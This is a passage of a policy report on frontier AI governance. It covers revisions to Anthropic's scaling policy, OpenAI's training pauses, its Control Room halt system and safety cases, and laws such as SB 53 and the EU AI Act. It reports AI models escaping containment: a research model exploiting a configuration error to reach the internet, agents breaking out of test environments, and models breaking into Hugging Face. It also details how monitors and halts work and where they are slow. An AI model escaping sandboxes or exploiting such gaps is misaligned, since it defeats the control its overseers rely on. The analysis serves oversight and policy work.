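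In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that its earlier policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so build them sooner. It had also hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act as well. It already expected that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

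### Eight versions in under three years

On its website, Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of changes to the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests, six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the threshold for automating AI research split in two |
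| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the Trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

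The early changes were small, but they show what happens when a developer is the only judge of its own rule. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had failed to follow the letter of its policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, for example, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, lengthened the interval between tests, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. A regulator might well have agreed, but Anthropic had found the breach, excused it and relaxed the rule itself, and outsiders knew only because the company told them.

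Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It made the standard easier to meet and took effect in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet the standard.

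The second version also had a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. Even before 2026, the strictness of the promise depended partly on what rivals did.

Meanwhile, the thresholds were becoming harder to apply. One covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

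### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's own obligations no longer include a general promise to pause when safeguards fall behind. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though it could do so without any policy.

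Some of the new terms depend on competitors. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's leaders judge whether both conditions are met, and the company would have no duty to delay if it were in second place, however dangerous its models were.

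Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of fixed requirements. The roadmap's goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models. These records would be a useful evidence control if outsiders could inspect them.

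By 2 April, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had achieved two of its goals, which were to launch several ambitious research projects on information security and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. Such goals are easy to grade because anyone can tell whether a company has launched a project or finished a report, but meeting them doesn't establish that the company's security has improved. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

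Anthropic also publishes a partly redacted Risk Report every three to six months. It covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm, what Anthropic has done about it and how much risk remains. In certain circumstances outside experts must review the report, with access to all or nearly all of the unredacted text, and publish their criticism. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models was yet capable enough to require such a review. At first Anthropic alone chose the reviewers. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice and can request a review itself.

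These measures help outsiders see what Anthropic is doing and compare it with a stated goal. A reviewer who finds the safeguards inadequate can say so publicly but cannot stop a training run. The new policy thus provides more of the information needed for oversight but restrains Anthropic less than the old one did.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but in biology they have not. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

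When in doubt, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards. This was feasible at ASL-3 but might have been impossible at higher levels. In a report on protecting model weights that Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND states that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic could neither rule out a danger nor meet the standard for guarding against it, a strict reading of the old policy would have required it to pause for years.

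Anthropic also did not get the help it had hoped for. Governments moved slowly, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if it had paused alone, developers with weaker protections would have set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, also told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced on.

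This argument is plausible if rivals with worse safeguards would have taken Anthropic's place. It is weaker if a pause by a leading developer would have pushed governments to act or given other developers a reason to slow down. Anthropic cannot know which would have happened, and it has a commercial interest in believing the first. It did reject one self-serving option, which was to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. Outsiders would have struggled to prove a violation, but Anthropic decided that loose definitions would undermine the spirit of the policy and openly changed the text instead.

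### Whether the promise ever bound Anthropic

Critics say the promise was never binding, because Anthropic dropped it when keeping it became burdensome. A promise to pause makes a difference only when the developer would rather continue. Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard, so nobody saw it stop a training run that Anthropic wanted to carry out. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee choosing where to work, had no remedy.

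The promise still had effects. To comply with ASL-3, Anthropic developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and several governments have since required developers to publish such frameworks. This account comes from Anthropic, which has reason to emphasise its successes, but the classifiers and the other companies' frameworks do exist.

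All of this happened while Anthropic could bear the burden of complying. No court could enforce the promise, so the penalty for breaking it was damage to Anthropic's reputation, and the promise was credible only as long as that damage would be worse for the company than a pause. The update procedure reduced the penalty further, because Anthropic could amend the policy, publish its reasons and comply with the new text instead of defying the old one.

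When a borrower breaks a loan covenant, the lender can ask for something in return for renegotiating it, such as a higher interest rate. When Anthropic changed its policy, no one negotiated for the public, which the pause was supposed to protect. The Trust came closest to filling that role, but the original procedure gave it only a right to be consulted.

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, raised a different concern with Time magazine. Fixed thresholds force a decision at a particular moment, but under a policy of regular reports, danger could grow a little with each model without ever setting off an alarm.

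### What a lock could have enforced

If the chips described earlier had existed in 2023, their guarantee processors would have halted any training run that lacked a signed licence. They could have stopped Anthropic's runs at the right moment only if someone had signalled to them that a model had crossed a threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate. If an outside evaluator had been responsible for signing the licences, Anthropic could not have resumed training by rewriting its policy.

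The evaluator would have faced the same ambiguity in the biology tests, so it would have needed a rule for inconclusive evidence. Refusing to sign could have stopped Anthropic's training for as long as a laboratory trial took, with no guarantee of a clear result. Signing unless the danger was proven would have let every run continue. Someone would have had to choose between these rules, even with a lock that enforced either one perfectly.

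Even carefully worded thresholds would have required judgement. In version 3.0, one threshold for AI research concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These tests differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same scarce chips, so capabilities may improve less than twice as fast. Version 3.1 specifies that Anthropic meant the rate at which capabilities improve, but a chip could not measure either that rate or researchers' productivity.

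A machine can check some individual safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to model weights, and to let only approved software run on employees' computers. Software can enforce both rules, and attestation could show an outsider that an approved classifier is running between a model and its users. These checks would not show that the safeguards were adequate together, especially after the company had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard covered.

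The procedure for changing the promise was the part best suited to technical enforcement. Under a simple version of the flexHEG designers' binding commitments, any weakening of the policy could take effect only six months after it was published. If this rule had applied to version 3.0, the old terms would have lasted until 24 August 2026, giving employees, customers and legislators time to object. A chip could check the date and the signatures. A court could also do this, without new hardware, if Anthropic had put the waiting period in a contract with an organisation willing to sue.

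### OpenAI pauses its own training

OpenAI had a written promise too. Its *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous capabilities, and the highest level is Critical. As quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached this level, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune describes the framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement. According to the framework's April 2025 text, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

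In July 2026, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed OpenAI that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capabilities for cyberattacks.

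OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed its work and strengthened its safeguards, which may have satisfied the promise to halt development. But "specified safeguards" could mean many things, and the framework lets OpenAI interpret the term.

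A longer list of safeguards followed the next pause. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) report that an automatic shutdown failed. Forkast also reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

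No court or regulator ordered this pause, and OpenAI says it hurt the company competitively. So a developer will sometimes stop voluntarily even when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. However, the pause lasted 11 days and dealt with a particular fault that engineers could find and repair, while the pause Anthropic feared had no foreseeable end. OpenAI's behaviour in September is therefore only weak evidence of what it would do if a safety problem took a year to solve.

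OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | No live internet access during training; isolated environments, which teams of OpenAI's own models try to escape; monitoring of all activity by frontier models |
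| Use by employees | Prior tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Further safety tests, a study of alerts from internal use, and testing by outside parties |

The ban on live internet access applies to the first stage. Once a model passes the review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, so the review has to establish whether the model is safe to connect. OpenAI has also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself time to meet its safety standards. It does not claim that its isolated environments cannot be breached.

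### How Control Room stops a job

The halt system is called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects all the work in which the company's researchers run models, including training, evaluation and data processing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the sequence:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or, when the risk is high enough, orders a pause.
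2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software that generates the output checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It finds that the job does not, and refuses the request.

This is a blocking control. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. A job can continue on an old permission until the cache updates. If a job ran 1,000 copies of a model and each wrote 100 tokens a second, they could produce 3.5 million tokens in 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

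The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring program orders a halt. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. A dangerous job might therefore have run for an hour after detection before anyone ordered a halt. By November the system paused work automatically if a research model reached the internet, which removed the human delay for that kind of breach but not for behaviour that is harder to classify.

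Under OpenAI's August rule, work stops unless staff can show that an alert is wrong. This settled what to do when they are uncertain, a problem Anthropic faced when its tests could neither prove nor rule out a danger. The rule is tolerable because a false alarm usually sets one job back by hours, while a pause across the whole company could set work back by weeks or months.

Control Room also fails closed: it blocks the models if it breaks down or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. A model or a careless engineer therefore cannot keep a job running by disabling the switch. However, a fault in Control Room would stop all OpenAI's frontier research, even if every job were harmless. General Lemnitzer feared this rigidity in nuclear locks, but interrupted research does far less damage than a disabled weapon in wartime. OpenAI runs its public services on a separate system, so its customers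 would not notice the stoppage.

Monitoring is more expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If competition intensified, managers would have a reason to monitor fewer jobs, and Control Room would receive fewer orders to stop jobs.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has also tried to make the judgement about adequate safeguards easier to examine. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. It starts from a claim, such as "this training run will not harm outside systems", breaks it into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls rigorous safety cases "an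 aspirational north star", because AI models change with every increase in capability and are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

The September incident shows that a safety case can be useful even when it is wrong. OpenAI's had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it. Because OpenAI had written down the assumption that failed, it could see which part of its argument was wrong and what it had to repair before training resumed. A general assurance that safeguards were adequate would have been harder to prove wrong.

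A safety case still needs a reader who can reject it. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear power station must satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to run the reactor. OpenAI both writes the safety case for a model it wants to train and decides whether that case is good enough.

### Keys and records outside the company

Control Room binds OpenAI's researchers and, as long as it works, its models, but not its management. Executives who wanted a job to continue despite a warning could tell staff not to order a halt, or to restore the job's permission. They could also replace the system. Their position resembles that of the Minuteman crews before 1977, who had the enabling code in their own launch centre.

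Control Room is better than a promise to stop dangerous jobs, which depends on someone noticing the danger, remembering the promise and acting in time. Control Room can act in seconds, at night and without a meeting. An executive who wanted to override it would also need engineers to carry out the order, and any of them might object or inform a journalist. Anthropic's revised procedure for reporting breaches of its policy, published in March 2026, also relies on employees. It gives them more channels for complaints and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. These are real obstacles to misconduct by management, but they depend on employees having the courage to challenge their employer.

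One remedy would be to give an outside evaluator a second key, so that OpenAI could still stop jobs by itself but would need the evaluator's signature to restart them after a serious halt. The evaluator would need enough access to judge whether the fault was gone, and enough staff to answer quickly. A review that added a week to the September pause would have extended it from 11 days to 18. A less intrusive arrangement would let the evaluator order a halt but leave the restart to OpenAI, which could resume at once if it disagreed. Under either arrangement, OpenAI would still own the machines and its engineers could build a way around the restriction, so the evaluator would also need a right to inspect the machines and a penalty for tampering.

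Disclosure would be less of a burden than a second key. Control Room could produce a signed record of each halt and restart, with the time, the reason and the person responsible. OpenAI could deposit a cryptographic commitment to the record with a regulator every day, so that nobody could rewrite it unnoticed before an investigation. Executives could still override a halt, but they would know that an investigator could find out. This would depend on the system recording every override, including an instruction never to order a halt in the first place.

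OpenAI currently decides most of what outsiders learn. Employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is internal. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In October, METR had already reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so outside assessment can find problems that a company has missed. But a company can withdraw access from assessors it has invited.

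Records that outsiders can check would also help with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise. Both companies now argue that a developer that holds back alone falls behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that every laboratory show adequate safeguards before passing an agreed level of capability, but it has left the exact thresholds open. If only OpenAI could read its halt system's records, Anthropic would have to take OpenAI's word that it was waiting at a threshold, and would have little reason to wait too.

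California is seeking a different kind of outside restraint on OpenAI, a court order requiring safeguards. In a lawsuit that EconoTimes reported on 18 November, the state says that the company's agents broke out of their test environments at least 80 times. OpenAI already has many safeguards, and a judge may not know better than its engineers which ones work. But if a court ordered OpenAI to keep them, management could not remove them just by changing company policy.

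## Laws that make published safety frameworks binding

At first, an AI developer that ignored its own published safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union goes further in one respect, because it can fine developers for failing to control serious risks even if they never promised to.

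### What California requires

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

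A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a kind the Act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework has to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights from theft.

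The Act lets each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards and change them later. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Even if SB 53 had covered Anthropic's promise to pause, Anthropic could have dropped the promise by publishing the new policy with its reasons, as it did.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

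SB 53 requires developers to report most incidents only if they cause injury, death or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's research model gained internet access in September without any reported injuries, so OpenAI had no duty to report the incident unless it met this exception.

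California therefore depends heavily on employees to learn what a developer has left out. Staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer may not punish them or silence them by contract. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

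Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, objecting that the original text imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3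 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could use them to specify what a vague duty requires. The office will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

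The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can either sign a code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for a written framework, or comply with its three chapters another way.

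| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforced by | California's Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and New York's Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

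The AI Office can also demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

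### What the fines can deter

A fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the developer's gain from the breach. The table applies this to a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in late 2026, and assumes a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it | Gain the fine would cancel |
|---|---|---|
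| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | 32 minutes | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act: $1.5 billion | 11 days | $750 million |

None of these fines would deter the developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain $2 billion by skipping an evaluation. Even if California were certain to catch the developer, it would have to prove more than 2,000 violations at the maximum penalty to outweigh that gain. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, but counting one per day for a year would still give too few.

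The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but its maximum is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. If a company's revenue rose from $15 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be $450 million, or a little over three days of current revenue.

California's fine is better at deterring breaches that save little money. If omitting a required report saved a developer $200,000 in staff time, the omission would lose money on average if the chance of paying the full $1 million fine were above 20 per cent. SB 53 can therefore plausibly get developers to publish documents, but its fine is far too small to make them delay a valuable model.

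The EU may also struggle to detect violations. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers. On 24 August, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

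### Costs beyond the fine

A regulator's other powers can cost a developer more than a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model. If a fifth of the developer's $50 billion in annual revenue comes from Europe, losing those sales for four months would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue. That is more than twice the maximum fine, and it would outweigh the $2 billion gain unless the company's costs also fell sharply.

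SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, but the Act preserves remedies under other laws. California's unfair-competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop an unlawful business practice. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an order requiring safeguards. Complying with such an order could delay a model for weeks and cost much more than $1 million.

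A lawsuit also allows discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Engineers' messages about a skipped test could become public and damage the company's reputation with customers and investors. SB 53 helps investigators by requiring developers that redact a published document to keep the full version for five years.

If a model hurts someone, the victim could use the framework as evidence of precautions the developer thought necessary, but would still have to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm. A 5 per cent chance of a $50 billion judgment has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, which would outweigh the gain from skipping the precaution if the company could pay the full judgment. The risk of such a lawsuit may matter more to a cautious company than any statutory fine, but a company that expects either to win the AI race or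 to go bankrupt has less reason to worry about it.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

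OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

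Before SB 53, OpenAI's interpretation of its framework would have been final. Now a court can decide what the framework means if the Attorney General brings a case. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the Midas Project cannot itself sue for a penalty.

SB 53 gives OpenAI only a partial defence. A company's statement about its compliance does not break the law if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misread its framework might still be in violation, though it would probably deserve a smaller penalty.

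### A reason to promise less

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", which the company can change but not violate or lie about. This gives a developer a reason to write a plan that is hard to violate.

Making published frameworks binding, as California's SB 53 does, can expose companies that make clearer promises to greater legal risk. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days later than its own policy required. If SB 53 had covered that policy, the delay might have been a violation, because the policy set an exact interval. The same delay would not have been a violation for a rival that had promised only to test "regularly". Lawyers at both companies would therefore advise vaguer wording next time. A developer could also give California a minimal framework and keep its more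 ambitious goals in a separate document labeled aspirational.

A $1 million fine should give developers only a modest incentive to write vague frameworks, since a penalty too small to change a developer's conduct is also unlikely to change its drafting much. Discovery and later lawsuits are stronger reasons to be vague. Raising the fine alone would make the frameworks vaguer, because developers would still write the rules they could be fined for breaking.

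A regulator can counter weak or vague commitments by setting minimum requirements. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require specifics such as named tests and fixed deadlines, as far as the RAISE Act allows. The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies however little a developer has promised, so vague wording protects the developer less. But the AI Office then has to decide which safeguards are adequate, a difficult judgement that California mostly leaves to the companies.

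### Rules that drift from their purpose

Legislators use proxies such as training compute and revenue to define which developers a law covers, because companies could not tell whether a phrase like "every dangerous developer" included them. Some legal researchers use the term "governance misspecification" for when a proxy stops tracking the rule's purpose, so that the rule covers the wrong cases or misses the right ones even if everyone obeys it.

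Under SB 53's revenue test, a start-up could raise $10 billion from investors and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, yet not have to publish a safety framework because it sold almost nothing. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model. However, the Act's penalties apply only to large developers, so California could not use them against the start-up even if it hid a serious incident. The compute test will also become looser as training methods improve, as would a fixed cap built into a chip.

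From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who the law covers. The legislature still has to pass any change.

A developer's compliance with its own framework is also a proxy for the law's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes. The Attorney General can check whether the company did what it wrote, but a company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still build something dangerous.

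### The order of 12 June 2026

Law can stop a model quickly, as a federal order showed in June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

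Americans lost access because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The order restricted access by nationality, so Anthropic could obey it only by cutting off everyone. This was governance misspecification too, at least if the government wanted to block only foreigners.

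The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger, but the government offered no public evidence against Anthropic's account.

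The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also governs chip exports. It lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce had regularly used such letters for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that export rules fit access to an AI model. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

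Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it without waiting for a court to settle these questions. The deterrence condition helps explain why. Anyone could see whether the models were still online, so a breach was almost certain to be detected, and wilful breaches of export law can bring prison sentences as well as fines. In such conditions, a legal order can work almost like a blocking control, with the Commerce Department as the key holder. Unlike a lock on a chip, the order needed no new hardware and could deal with a concern that nobody had written into a rule beforehand.

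Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Axios reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

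### Licensing without a published standard

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch the model widely. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing, because a developer that had seen Anthropic lose two models could hardly treat a request as optional.

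The administration completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, lists what this left uncertain, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share those models with foreign governments. Without the text, developers cannot prepare to meet the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally.

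Conner fears that a president could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes much of the administration's agenda. Conner also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the order came during a separate dispute between the administration and Anthropic, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation. The problem would remain even if the motives were good, because the next president will have the same power.

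Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. Conner would make such restrictions temporary, require officials to disclose them, and let courts review them and Congress override them. To keep review from slowing the government down, a law could allow an immediate halt that expired after, say, two weeks unless officials justified it to a judge. Under such a law, Commerce could have acted just as fast on 12 June but would have had to give its reasons by the 26th.

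### Whether the state laws will last

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A developer could not reduce its duty of care by publishing less, because the duty is a standard that does not depend on what the developer promises. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its reporting duties and whistleblower protection, federal officials would have less information to guide their use of these new powers.

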